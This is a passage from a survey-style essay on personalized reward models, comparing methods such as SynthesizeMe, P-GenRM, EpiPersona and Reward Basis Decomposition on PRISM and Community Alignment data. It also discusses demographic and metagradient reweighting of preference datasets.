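The testing is weaker than it looks, because a random guess between two answers is right half the time. Suppose the method checks each of ten sets of explanations on five comparisons, and all the explanations are no better than guessing. If the results are independent, there is still an 87% chance that at least one set gets four or more of the five right.

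Ryan and colleagues evaluated the method on 378 PRISM users from PersonalRewardBench, the benchmark they had filtered to remove easier pairs. The columns show held-out accuracy (%) by Llama model size. The 95% intervals are about ±1.3 points for the judges and ±1.7 points for the reward models.

| Model and user information | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, nothing about the user | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
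| Judge, demographics | 55.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Judge, persona only | 52.2 | 55.0 | 53.8 |
| Judge, examples only | 51.7 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Judge, persona and examples | 52.1 | 55.2 | 57.0 |
| Shared reward model, nothing about the user | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Shared reward model, persona | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |

With the largest model, past choices beat demographics by almost four points. Ryan and colleagues conclude that interaction history is more useful than demographic data, although demographics did better with the smallest model. They also tested seven judges from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, and SynthesizeMe raised PRISM accuracy for all of them, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. The gain is small but too consistent to be chance.

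The persona may contribute little. The best result with the 70B judge came from examples alone, and the persona alone did no better than an empty profile. Ryan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched what a PRISM participant had said they wanted from an AI model. Personas written by the 70B model matched the right participant 56% of the time and a random participant 46% to 47% of the time, so most of what they contain evidently applies to many people.

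All the prompted judges score roughly six points or more below the shared reward model, which Ryan and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of PRISM comparisons. Describing a user to a judge doesn't make up for its lack of training on what PRISM participants generally like. Even with that training, the reward model didn't clearly benefit from personas, which changed its accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.5 points, all within the margin of error.

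### Profiles that change with the prompt

SynthesizeMe writes one persona per user, but the same person may want brevity while driving and a livelier style in casual conversation. *P-GenRM*, from Alibaba's Qwen-Character team, therefore writes a new profile for every prompt. It reads three of the user's past choices, plus any stated wishes, and describes what the user probably wants in this situation. It then turns the description into weighted criteria and scores both answers against them. When one participant asked for music, it gave helpfulness a weight of 30, factuality 20 and fluency 15.

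Training has three stages. A Llama model first learns to imitate evaluations of this kind written by o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for scoring the preferred answer higher. It also gets a smaller reward for covering the user's explicit wishes, which it has to infer from past choices. This stage is meant to prepare the model for users who state nothing about themselves. The last stage gradually adds more of the difficult cases.

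On the filtered PRISM pairs, the 8B version reached 65.3%, compared with 63.3% for a shared reward model of the same size. At 70B, the figures were 66.2% and 63.4%. Standard errors over five runs were between 0.6 and 0.8 points, so the 8B lead was about two and a half standard errors. The 8B version reached 68.1% when it averaged 16 evaluations for the user and combined them with evaluations based on eight similar users.

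This is better evidence for conditioning than any result from prompted judges. When the 8B model scored answers using only the preferences of the eight similar users, accuracy dropped to 57.7%, so the user's own information clearly affects its predictions. But a model trained to follow a profile will also make mistakes when given someone else's, and that could explain much of the drop. A more informative test would compare the model with the same kind of judge, trained in the same way on the same data but without a profile. The published tests remove training stages instead. The user's past choices may also include some from earlier turns of the same conversation, which would make them more informative than choices from another day.

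*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rules out that overlap by drawing each user's history from other conversations. Its method sits between written profiles and latent types. A language model turns each past choice into a list of numbers that should capture the reason behind it. The method then replaces that list with the nearest entry in a codebook, a limited set of persona codes that all users share. Two people who want directness, one at work and the other while shopping, should get the same code. The model combines the user's codes with the current prompt, and either writes a description for a judge to read or scores the answers directly.

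With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, these descriptions brought PRISM accuracy to 59.4%, compared with 57.2% for SynthesizeMe and 56.3% without personalization. The 95% intervals are about ±1.3 points, so the lead over SynthesizeMe is uncertain. The lead seems to come mostly from prompts unlike anything in the user's history. On those prompts, EpiPersona's accuracy fell by 4 points, while SynthesizeMe and a similar method lost 14 to 18.

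The version that scores answers directly reached 60.2% with a 3B model and 58.5% with an 8B model, compared with 56.6% and 57.1% for the unpersonalized reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained. Those baselines are weak, since Ryan and colleagues' shared reward models scored 61.7% and 64.3% on what are presumably the same test pairs. The pairs are presumably the same because the two groups' figures for variational preference learning match to the second decimal.

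Inferring profiles from choices also complicates the response to users who decline to state their attributes. Zhang and colleagues warn that a learned persona can encode political beliefs, health conditions or economic status that the user never disclosed. A participant who left the religion field blank may still reveal their religion by which reply to a grieving user they prefer. A written profile at least lets that person see the inference and delete it, which they can't readily do with a list of codes.

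## The case that these datasets improve a shared model but not individual ones

Cai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues each reran many personalized methods side by side on PRISM. In both sets of experiments, most of the improvement came from training one shared reward model on everybody's comparisons. This raised accuracy by about 5 points over the pretrained model, and the best personalized method added less than 2 points more.

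On the middle view, this pattern is real. A general reward model learned its scores from other data, so it makes mistakes on PRISM's short answers to personal and controversial questions. A few thousand diverse comparisons can correct many of those mistakes, because every participant's choices contribute to the same correction. But only a participant's own 40 or so pairs show what sets that person apart. People may well disagree a great deal, though the data don't show an individual's disagreements clearly enough for a model to predict them.

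The correction does generalize to new people. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adapted a 7-billion-parameter language model to 21,474 preference pairs from 1,113 PRISM participants. The adapted model picked the preferred answer 64.0% of the time for 278 participants whose choices were not used in training.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in PRISM-X, where they trained chat models directly on PRISM's comparisons, without a reward model. Returning participants, who didn't know which model was which, rated the model trained on pooled comparisons 4.3 points out of 100 above the original. A model that also learned a separate code for each participant scored 5.8 points above the original, so pooled training accounted for about three quarters of the gain.

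### Splitting each user's weights in two

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to separate what users have in common from what is personal. Like LoRe, it scores answers with $K$ basis functions that all users share. It then splits each user's weights into two parts:

$$r_u(x,A) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\bar{w}_k + \delta_{u,k}\right) b_k(x,A)$$

Here $\bar{w}_k$ is the population's weight on basis function $k$, and $\delta_{u,k}$ is user $u$'s deviation from it. Either can be negative. Setting every deviation to zero turns the fitted model into a shared reward model, and the resulting loss of accuracy measures how much the deviations contributed.

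In the example of Ana and Ben, one basis function rewards clear explanations and the other rewards religious content. Both users like clarity, so the shared weights are (1, 0). Ana's deviation is (0, 1) and Ben's is (0, −1). The two replies to a grieving user are equally clear but differ by 2 points in religious content, and the model predicts 88% of each person's choices between them. It also predicts 88% of each person's choices between a clear and a muddled explanation of mortgages, which differ by 2 points in clarity.

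Without the deviations, the mortgage predictions stay at 88%, but the predictions for the grieving user drop to 50%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, accuracy would fall from 88% to 69%. Accuracy would hardly change if nearly all the pairs were like the mortgage one.

The split between shared weights and individual deviations isn't unique without a further rule, because adding 1 to a shared weight and subtracting 1 from everyone's deviation leaves all scores the same. Training therefore penalizes large deviations much more than large shared weights, which pushes whatever users have in common into the shared weights. Eldagla and colleagues call the combination of basis functions defined by the shared weights the population direction. It is a list of 4,096 weights on the backbone's representation, and each user has a similar list of their own.

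### What the personal part added

For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues used English-language comparisons from 200 annotators with at least 50 usable pairs each. The median annotator had 225 pairs, over five times the PRISM average. They held out whole conversation turns so that pairs from one turn never appeared in both training and test data. They ran the experiment with five random seeds and several basis sizes. The pretrained Skywork model got 64.0% of the held-out pairs right, and the fitted model got about 67.0%. Setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points.

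Eldagla and colleagues chose a penalty a thousand times stronger for deviations than for the shared part, which might have suppressed real personal differences. They therefore refitted the model with nine penalty strengths, including zero. The deviations didn't help at any of these strengths, and they didn't help the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs either.

The PRISM experiment used 1,029 participants and 15,754 held-out pairs, a median of 15 per person. The shared direction scored 63.3%, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained model. A participant's own direction predicted their choices no better than a direction fitted to another participant. The 63.3% comes from a single split, but it is close to Raj's 64.0% and to the 64.4% that Cai and colleagues got from their shared model.

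Eldagla and colleagues also found that on Community Alignment the shared direction leans slightly towards confidence, helpfulness and fluency, beyond what the pretrained model already rewarded. Length doesn't explain its success there, since choosing the answer with more words would be right only 50.8% of the time.

The correction transfers better to new people than to new kinds of data. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators in half and fitted a shared direction to each half. One half's direction predicted 67.0% of the other half's held-out choices, almost as many as the direction fitted to those annotators (67.2%). But a direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the pretrained model's 63.6%. A small dataset can thus improve a reward model for people who judge similar conversations and make it worse for others.

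The experiment with new users should have favoured personalization, because the basis was already fitted and each new user required only a few weights. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the basis and shared weights to 140 Community Alignment annotators, kept both fixed, and then fitted deviations for the other 60. The pretrained model scored 63.8% on these users. The table gives held-out accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

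| Pairs from each new user | Shared part only | Shared and personal parts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

With 5 or 10 pairs, the deviations mostly fitted chance patterns in the user's choices. A better-tuned method would have avoided the loss by keeping the deviations closer to zero, but it would only have matched the shared direction. With only sixty users, a small benefit could also have gone unnoticed.

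### Would the method have found personal tastes?

A method that can't detect personal tastes would produce the same null results. To check, Eldagla and colleagues built 60 artificial users who liked some qualities and disliked others, and had them judge the same pool of 1,200 answers. In one run, a single direction shared by all users predicted 52% of the held-out choices, while the users' own directions predicted 91%. On average, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 points. In PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

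They then planted a preference in PRISM itself, using 15 pairs per participant. For each pair, they took the difference between the backbone's representations of the chosen and rejected answers, removed its component along one particular direction, and inserted an artificial signal there. The signal pointed one way for one group of participants and the opposite way for the other, as if one group always chose the more fluent answer and the other always chose the less fluent one.

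Accuracy rose from 54% without the signal to 83% with it. Participants' own directions scored 88% and a single direction for everyone 57%. So 15 comparisons per person are enough to reveal a strong and consistent division between people, and the real PRISM choices evidently don't contain one that this method can use. (The 54% is below even the pretrained model's 59%, so this fit was weaker than the main one, perhaps because it used less data.)

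The planted signal was very strong, though. It was half as long as a typical difference between two answers, while a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions normally accounts for about 1/64 of that length. The signal was therefore about 32 times larger than what it replaced, and it was present in every comparison. Making it eight times stronger still left accuracy at 83%, which suggests that even the weaker version was far above the level needed for detection. Eldagla and colleagues reported no results for a weaker signal, so we don't know what that level is.

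They acknowledge that the real data could contain preferences that are weaker or take another form. Someone who picks the warmer answer 55% of the time would be very hard to spot. A weighted sum may also miss tastes that depend on the situation, such as enjoying jokes except when the subject is serious. All the experiments used the same backbone, a reward model trained to score answers for people in general. Its representation may have lost details that matter only to some users, and another backbone might have kept them. The personal parts were also learned from choices alone, so the results provide little evidence about whether a participant's written instructions would help.

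### What personalized models have to beat

Researchers who report gains from personalization can reply that Reward Basis Decomposition is a poor way to personalize. Their results count against the middle view only if the personalized model beats a shared model trained on the same people's comparisons. Beating a pretrained model isn't enough, because the shared model already does that.

Some experiments, such as those in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), test a method on users that researchers constructed to have different preferences. These experiments can show that the method finds personal structure where it exists, but not that PRISM contains any.

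*P-GenRM* does include a shared model, and its personalized score of 65.3%, against 63.3% for the shared model, is the strongest evidence on PRISM against this case. Its results for OpenAI's o3, which had no training on PRISM participants' choices for this purpose, favor personalization even more. On the filtered pairs, o3 scored 56.3% without information about the user and 63.9% when it inferred a persona and scoring criteria from the user's past choices and stated wishes. This gain of 7.5 points is much too large to be noise.

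But the personalized version of o3 also had to write out weighted criteria before scoring, which may help by itself. Even so, it only matched a shared model with 8 billion parameters. Much of the accuracy of the trained version of *P-GenRM* also comes from other people's choices. After the first training stage, the 8B model scored 57.1% when given the user's information. The two later stages, which rewarded it for correctly predicting users' choices, added the remaining 8 points. Those stages could have taught it to use profiles better, to recognize what PRISM participants generally like, or both.

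Cai and colleagues trained the shared and personalized models on the same choices, and their tests of basis size help to isolate the effect of personalization. With a single basis function, a user's weight can only scale the shared score or, if it is negative, reverse it, so users with positive weights all get the same ranking. Adding a second function lets their rankings differ, and Cai and colleagues describe the resulting improvement as slight.

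The paper also reports 37.9% accuracy for the tenth of unseen PRISM users whom its method predicted worst. Luck alone could explain this below-chance result, even if these people don't have unusual tastes. About half of each person's six conversations went into the test set, or roughly ten turns. If every user were equally predictable, with a 65% chance of a correct prediction on each of ten pairs, the worst tenth would still score about 37% by luck.

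Some comparisons give the shared model an advantage. In Ryan and colleagues' experiments, shared models beat VPL and PAL on PRISM by 3 to 10 points, but they could also learn from unfiltered data because they didn't need a history for each user. When Cai and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same data, VPL tied with the shared model. Ryan and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they added personas to the shared reward model and found no clear benefit.

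Dropping the shared training altogether works badly. *EXACT* (2026) includes a baseline that trains a separate add-on to a language model for each of 10 PRISM users, using about 20 preference pairs per user. Its accuracy was between 50% and 59%, depending on the language model.

Raj's results show that a model can learn real differences between people that have no bearing on their choices. Some PRISM participants spread their ratings over the whole slider and others stay within a narrow range. Raj converted the shared model's score into a predicted rating with a personal line:

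$$\text{rating} = \alpha_u \times \text{score} + \beta_u$$

The slope $\alpha_u$ reflects how far apart a participant's ratings tend to be, and $\beta_u$ how high they are overall. To avoid overfitting, Raj pulled both numbers towards the population average, more strongly when a participant's ratings contained little information. With this personal adjustment, the typical error in predicted ratings fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. But raising or stretching all of one person's scores doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, and pairwise accuracy was 68.3% with or without the adjustment.

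### Predicting disagreement without knowing who disagrees

Even if a model can't predict what a particular person wants, it may be able to predict that people will disagree about a reply. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes models of individual annotators from models of the distribution of labels a population would give. Predicting the distribution doesn't require a record of who gave each label, but the training data should include several people's judgements of the same answers, as part of Community Alignment does.

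Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, work with a model that gives each answer a mean score $r$ and a spread $s$. It treats people's opinions of the answer as a bell curve with that centre and width. The probability that someone prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\sqrt{s(x,A)^2 + s(x,B)^2}}\right)$$

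where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher than B's. If both spreads are 0.5, 92% of people prefer A. If both are 2, only 64% do. A Bradley–Terry model has no spread to adjust, so it can represent the second case only by shrinking the gap between the scores, as if A were barely better.

Comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spreads, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities the same. Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels for each answer, called anchors, which record whether the answer clears a low and a high quality threshold.

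Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and that 84% of people would put an answer above the lower one and 50% above the higher one. The mean is 1, because half the curve lies above that point. Since 84% of a bell curve lies above the point one spread below the mean, the lower threshold is at that point and the spread is 2. If instead 98% of people would put an answer above the lower threshold and 2% above the higher one, nearly everyone finds it middling, and it has a mean of 0 and a spread of only 0.5.

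In experiments on existing preference data, Fang and colleagues took these labels from other reward models or AI judges. They report better results than competing methods on four datasets with divided preferences. But a label made by thresholding one automatic score doesn't measure how much people disagree about that answer, so the fitted spread may partly reflect how hard the score is to predict. PRISM's slider ratings could supply human labels instead, although researchers would first have to account for differences in how participants use the slider.

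A bell curve also misrepresents an answer that half of people love and half hate, because it puts most opinions in the middle, where there are hardly any. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each level of a rating scale its own probability, so the predicted distribution can have two peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also predicts whole distributions and compares them with repeated human ratings of the same answers. Its predictions matched the human distributions better than single scores did, and more often had several peaks where annotators were more divided.

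Predicting the full distribution of people's ratings may also make better use of noisy labels. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that models trained to predict only the variance can overfit noise, while the full distribution gives a model more structure to learn from.

These models can predict when a reply will divide a chatbot's users, but they don't give the chatbot a complete alternative point of view to adopt. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) provides such points of view by learning a collection of reward functions, without using annotators' identities or predefined groups. If 70% of people prefer the religious reply, functions making up 70% of the collection are meant to rank it first. Developers can then train a separate language model on each function.

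Matching these percentages doesn't show which preferences the same people hold. Suppose half of the annotators prefer religious replies to secular ones and half prefer short replies to long ones. A pair of functions could match both percentages if one favoured short religious replies and the other long secular ones. A pair that favoured long religious replies and short secular ones could match them too, but it would describe a different group of people. Further comparisons that vary both qualities at once could help distinguish the two pairs, as could the annotator records in Community Alignment, which show whether people who choose religious replies also tend to choose short ones.

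## The case for using small datasets to evaluate and to reweight larger collections

A pollster who asks 1,000 randomly chosen people can estimate what share of a country prefers one of two answers to within about 3 percentage points. That sample is large enough because the pollster is estimating a single number. A reward model has to predict choices between answers that nobody in the sample has seen, which requires fitting thousands or millions of parameters. On this view, developers should use a small, carefully recruited sample to evaluate finished models and to decide which parts of a much larger collection to weight more heavily, but train mostly on the larger collection.

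Some of Raj's results on PRISM fit this view. The 7-billion-parameter model that reached 64.0% on unseen participants scored about three points higher than a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same comparisons, so the extra accuracy came from the larger backbone, not from PRISM. But the 5,402 test pairs, from only 278 people, were enough to tell the two models apart. The margin of error on each accuracy is about 1.3 points, or somewhat more because pairs from the same person aren't independent.

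Researchers tend to hold only parts of this view. Kirk and colleagues suggested using PRISM for both training and evaluation. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses about 85% of PRISM's participants in each country to fine-tune country-specific reward models and the remaining 15% to test them. Driss and colleagues come closest to the full view because they use a small dataset to steer training on a large one, but they got their best results when they also trained on most of the small dataset.

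### Choosing a model for a population

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to study how the choice of raters affects everyone else. In each simulated trial, they drew a panel from the census-matched British or American sample and picked the model that the panel's members had rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model suited a wider population by its average rating and by how often people had rated it highest among the opening replies. Some panels were random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, and others were made up of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

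Smaller panels more often picked a model that suited the population poorly. In the American sample, all-male panels picked worse models for the population than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels did slightly better than mixed ones for the population as a whole but left non-white participants worse off, a loss that the overall average does not show.

No model was the first choice of a majority. The most popular model in the American sample was people's favourite 45% of the time when it appeared with three randomly chosen competitors, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Its share against all 20 competitors at once could only be lower.

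Even a carefully chosen sample can be too small to identify the best model. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 participants and ranked the 21 models, the top ten were nearly tied. The ranking also depended on where people lived and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among African participants. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, since the average participant rated only 14 of the models.

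In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) worked on a much larger scale. They recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, using Prolific, the research-recruitment company they work for. Each participant sent every message to two anonymous models at once, then said which was better. The researchers estimated each model's overall strength, with adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the groups to match census figures.

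Age made the most difference to how models ranked. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. The groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, about 1,850 to 2,640 each, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why age mattered more. But many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, and 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety were ties, so even 23,000 people couldn't rank the models on those qualities.

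Developers can test reward models in a similar way before using them to train a chatbot. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) used seven open reward models to score multiple-choice options, converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the percentages of people who chose each option. The questions came from PRISM and from OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions answered by people in 60 demographic groups. The models' match with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of that range may reflect how far apart each model's scores are, because large gaps become near-certain answers when the scores are converted into percentages.

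On OpinionQA, the seven reward models largely agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Prompting the models to represent a particular group didn't overcome these biases. A chatbot trained on any of these reward models would therefore probably favour much the same people.

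*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) collected people's reasons as well as their choices. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 value-laden prompts. They also rated criteria for a good answer, such as giving both sides of an argument, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The researchers turned the ratings into a rule for scoring new answers to the same prompts.

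In a follow-up with 982 people and new answers to 140 of the prompts, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. Averaging cancels out much of the noise and many personal quirks, so a crowd's ranking is easier to predict than one person's. Supporters of using small datasets for evaluation can reasonably argue that the purpose is to predict the group's preferences, which the criteria do better than they predict individual members' preferences. The shorter version, with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, does about as well, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. OpenAI has used input from what appears to be the same group to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, adopting some of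 the proposed changes and rejecting others.

### Weighting comparisons by group

An evaluation can show that a model suits one group better than another, but it doesn't fix the training data. Survey researchers correct unbalanced samples with post-stratification, which makes answers from underrepresented groups count more. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to Meta's survey-weighting software, describe the method. Up to a constant factor, the weight of each answer from group $g$ is

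$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

where $P_g$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_g$ is its share of the sample. Suppose a pool of 100,000 comparisons is 90% from group A and 10% from group B, and a developer wants to serve a population that is half and half.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in the pool | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the pool | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the target | 50% | 50% |
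| Weight per comparison | 0.56 | 5 |
| Weighted number of comparisons | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Training then multiplies the loss for each comparison by its weight. If everyone in group A chooses like Ana, who picks the religious reply 88% of the time, and everyone in group B chooses like Ben, who picks it 12% of the time, the religious reply accounts for 80% of the unweighted choices. A shared reward model would learn a reward gap of 1.4 between the two replies. With the weights, each reply accounts for half the choices, so the gap is 0.

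Weighting reduces precision, because half of the result now depends on only 10,000 comparisons. A standard formula from the statistician Leslie Kish estimates the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the weights add up to 100,000 and their squares to about 277,800, so the effective sample size is 36,000. That is better than balancing the pool by discarding 80,000 of group A's comparisons, which would leave 20,000. But if group B had supplied only 100 of the 100,000 comparisons, each of those 100 would need a weight of 500, and the effective sample size would be about 400.

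The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Group B's 10,000 comparisons provide much less information about the group if they come from 50 people than if they come from 5,000. When each person makes dozens of comparisons, counting people is safer than counting comparisons.

Balancing several characteristics at once is harder. Seven characteristics with four categories each make 16,384 combinations, more than ten times the number of people in PRISM, so most combinations would be empty. Raking, a common alternative, adjusts the weights to match the totals for one characteristic at a time, repeating until all the totals match. It doesn't guarantee the right totals for combinations of characteristics, such as young religious graduates.

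A few very large weights can also dominate the result. Yao and Tikhonov (2026) explain in *Post-stratified importance sampling* that such weights distort the usual error estimate for a weighted average even more than they distort the average itself. They consider other checks, such as the largest weight's share of the total, more stable than the effective sample size.

### Demographic weighting in practice

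Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated the effect of weighting on models that detect offensive tweets. They started with real labels for 3,000 tweets and created a population in which half the people were more easily offended than the rest. One training set had six labels per tweet from the less easily offended group and only three from the other. Models trained on it predicted the population's judgements less well as the difference between the groups increased. When they duplicated the three labels from the more easily offended group, the errors in the predicted probabilities fell to about the level reached with balanced data.

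Classification accuracy barely changed. For hate speech, which is rarer, duplicating labels brought no clear benefit on the full test set, though it seemed to help on ambiguous tweets. Tests of reward models could also miss a benefit if they measure only accuracy. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of people prefer an answer, and weighting lowers that to a more accurate 60%. The answer still ranks first, so held-out accuracy stays the same.

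Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied demographic weights to PRISM itself by adapting sortition, the lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. Their lottery draws 145-person panels of PRISM participants that match US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. It also maximizes the least likely participant's chance of selection. The researchers then trained either on one panel or on all participants, each weighted by their chance of selection.

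They trained Llama models directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, using four versions of the data:

| Training data | People | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| All of PRISM, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 |
| One panel drawn by the lottery | 145 | 5,737 |

GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 test questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped draw up in an earlier project, then ranked the models' answers. With 8-billion-parameter models, the weighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The panel version beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time and the version trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time. The versions ranked in the same order with smaller models.

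The small advantage of weighting may not come from the demographic weights. The weighted version also gave each person equal influence before applying those weights, while the unweighted version gave more influence to people who had supplied more pairs.

The panel's much larger lead is harder to explain. Sana and colleagues prove that the panel's training loss, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, equals the weighted loss, so both methods target the same population. Because all versions had the same number of training steps, the panel version was trained on each pair about 20 times, versus twice for the full dataset. But the models ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened the panel version's training so that it changed only as much as the other models did.

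This panel may have been unusually good by chance. The researchers trained on only one panel, and their intervals cover variation between questions, not between panels. Only 56 of its 145 members had taken part from the United States, so it isn't obvious why the panel would represent American values better than PRISM's own US sample. Whatever the explanation, the best model was trained on the smallest dataset, which counts against the view that small datasets are poor training data.

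### Learning the weights from a target set

Post-stratification requires knowing who made each comparison. Sana and colleagues point out that public preference datasets rarely include such detailed demographics, and Petrova and colleagues note that Arena's visitors are anonymous. Driss and colleagues avoid the problem by working out how much each comparison in the pool helps on a trusted target set, whoever made it:

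1. Every comparison in the pool starts with a weight of 1. A small reward model trains on the weighted comparisons for part of a run, typically 5% to 10%.
2. The researchers measure the model's loss on the target set.
3. For each comparison in the pool, they calculate how the target loss would have changed if its weight had been slightly larger. They call this number a metagradient, because it traces the effect of the weight through all the training steps in between.
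4. They raise the weights of comparisons that reduce the target loss and lower the others, but never below zero.
5. Training continues with the new weights. After each complete run, the model starts again from scratch but the weights carry over, usually for about ten runs. A separate set of 100 comparisons determines which version to keep.

The calculation in step 3 is easiest to see for a single training step. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters before the step, $\theta'$ for those after it and $\eta$ for the step size, then

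$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta') \cdot \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on comparison $i$ in the pool. Each gradient, written $\nabla$, lists how the loss would change if each parameter increased. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, so giving the comparison more weight reduces the target loss.

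Suppose most people in the target set prefer the secular reply to the grieving user. Raising that reply's score relative to the religious one reduces the loss on both the target set and every comparison in the pool where someone chose the secular reply, so those comparisons gain weight while the others lose it. Driss and colleagues found that looking ahead only one step at a time worked much worse than following longer stretches of training.

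Separate weights for 155,577 comparisons cannot be applied to new data, so the researchers also learned a 4,609-parameter rule that computes a weight from numerical representations of the prompt and both answers. They learned weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and successfully reused them to train models with up to 7 billion parameters.

One target set contained 6,796 comparisons of answers about mathematics, science and coding (STEM). Without weights, a reward model trained on the Arena comparisons had a loss of 0.663 on separate STEM test data, barely better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. They also helped when the pool contained comparisons from suspected bots, and when the researchers combined human choices with a larger number of choices by Gemini. Without weights, that combination did no better than the human choices alone.

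The target can also be a ranking of chatbots instead of a set of comparisons. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues adjusted the weights so that a reward model's average scores put chatbots in the same order as human votes did. Across nine splits, the median rank correlation with the human order rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on chatbots left out of the weighting. In principle, the same method could fit a reward model to one group's ranking of models, such as the one Petrova and colleagues estimated for people over 55.

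### Training on the target data or weighting with it

Driss and colleagues also directly compared training on target data with using it to learn weights. They started with about 33,000 Arena comparisons and added a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the 6,796 STEM pairs. At each budget, they tried three uses of the STEM pairs: all for ordinary training, all for learning weights, or 250 for learning weights and the rest for training. Splitting the pairs gave the lowest loss on held-out STEM data at every budget. The 250 pairs were about 15% of the STEM data at the smallest budget and less than 4% at the largest.

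A small number of comparisons was therefore more useful for weighting than as extra training data, but the rest were still useful for training. This supports using part of a small dataset to reweight a larger one and the rest for training. The best division could be different, since 250 was the only split tested.

A theoretical result in the same paper suggests why so few examples can be enough. Driss and colleagues analyse a simplified prediction problem with more features than examples. About half of the large pool has correct labels, and the errors in the other half create a false association with an irrelevant feature. If a model trains on the whole pool and then fine-tunes on a fixed number of correct target examples, some of the false association remains however large the pool grows. If the target examples instead help choose which part of the pool to train on, the expected error shrinks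 to zero. The proof works with as few as four target examples.

The proof assumes that the target labels contain no errors and that the procedure finds the best subset, which real training doesn't guarantee. When the target was 3,000 comparisons of answers to expert-level questions and the training data was the full Arena pool, the first few weight updates improved the test loss, but later ones overfitted to chance patterns in the target. PRISM is large enough to provide a target of that size, but overfitting could be worse because its participants' choices are hard to predict even for models trained on them.

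Neither the STEM target nor the expert target represents a diverse population. A STEM choice that conflicts with the target is often a mistake, such as preferring a wrong proof, and should lose weight. But the method would also reduce the weight of a conflicting choice about religion or abortion, which may be someone's considered opinion. The choice of target can also affect predictions for people it doesn't cover. Eldagla and colleagues found that a correction learned from PRISM made predictions worse on Community Alignment.

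### Missing opinions and single averages

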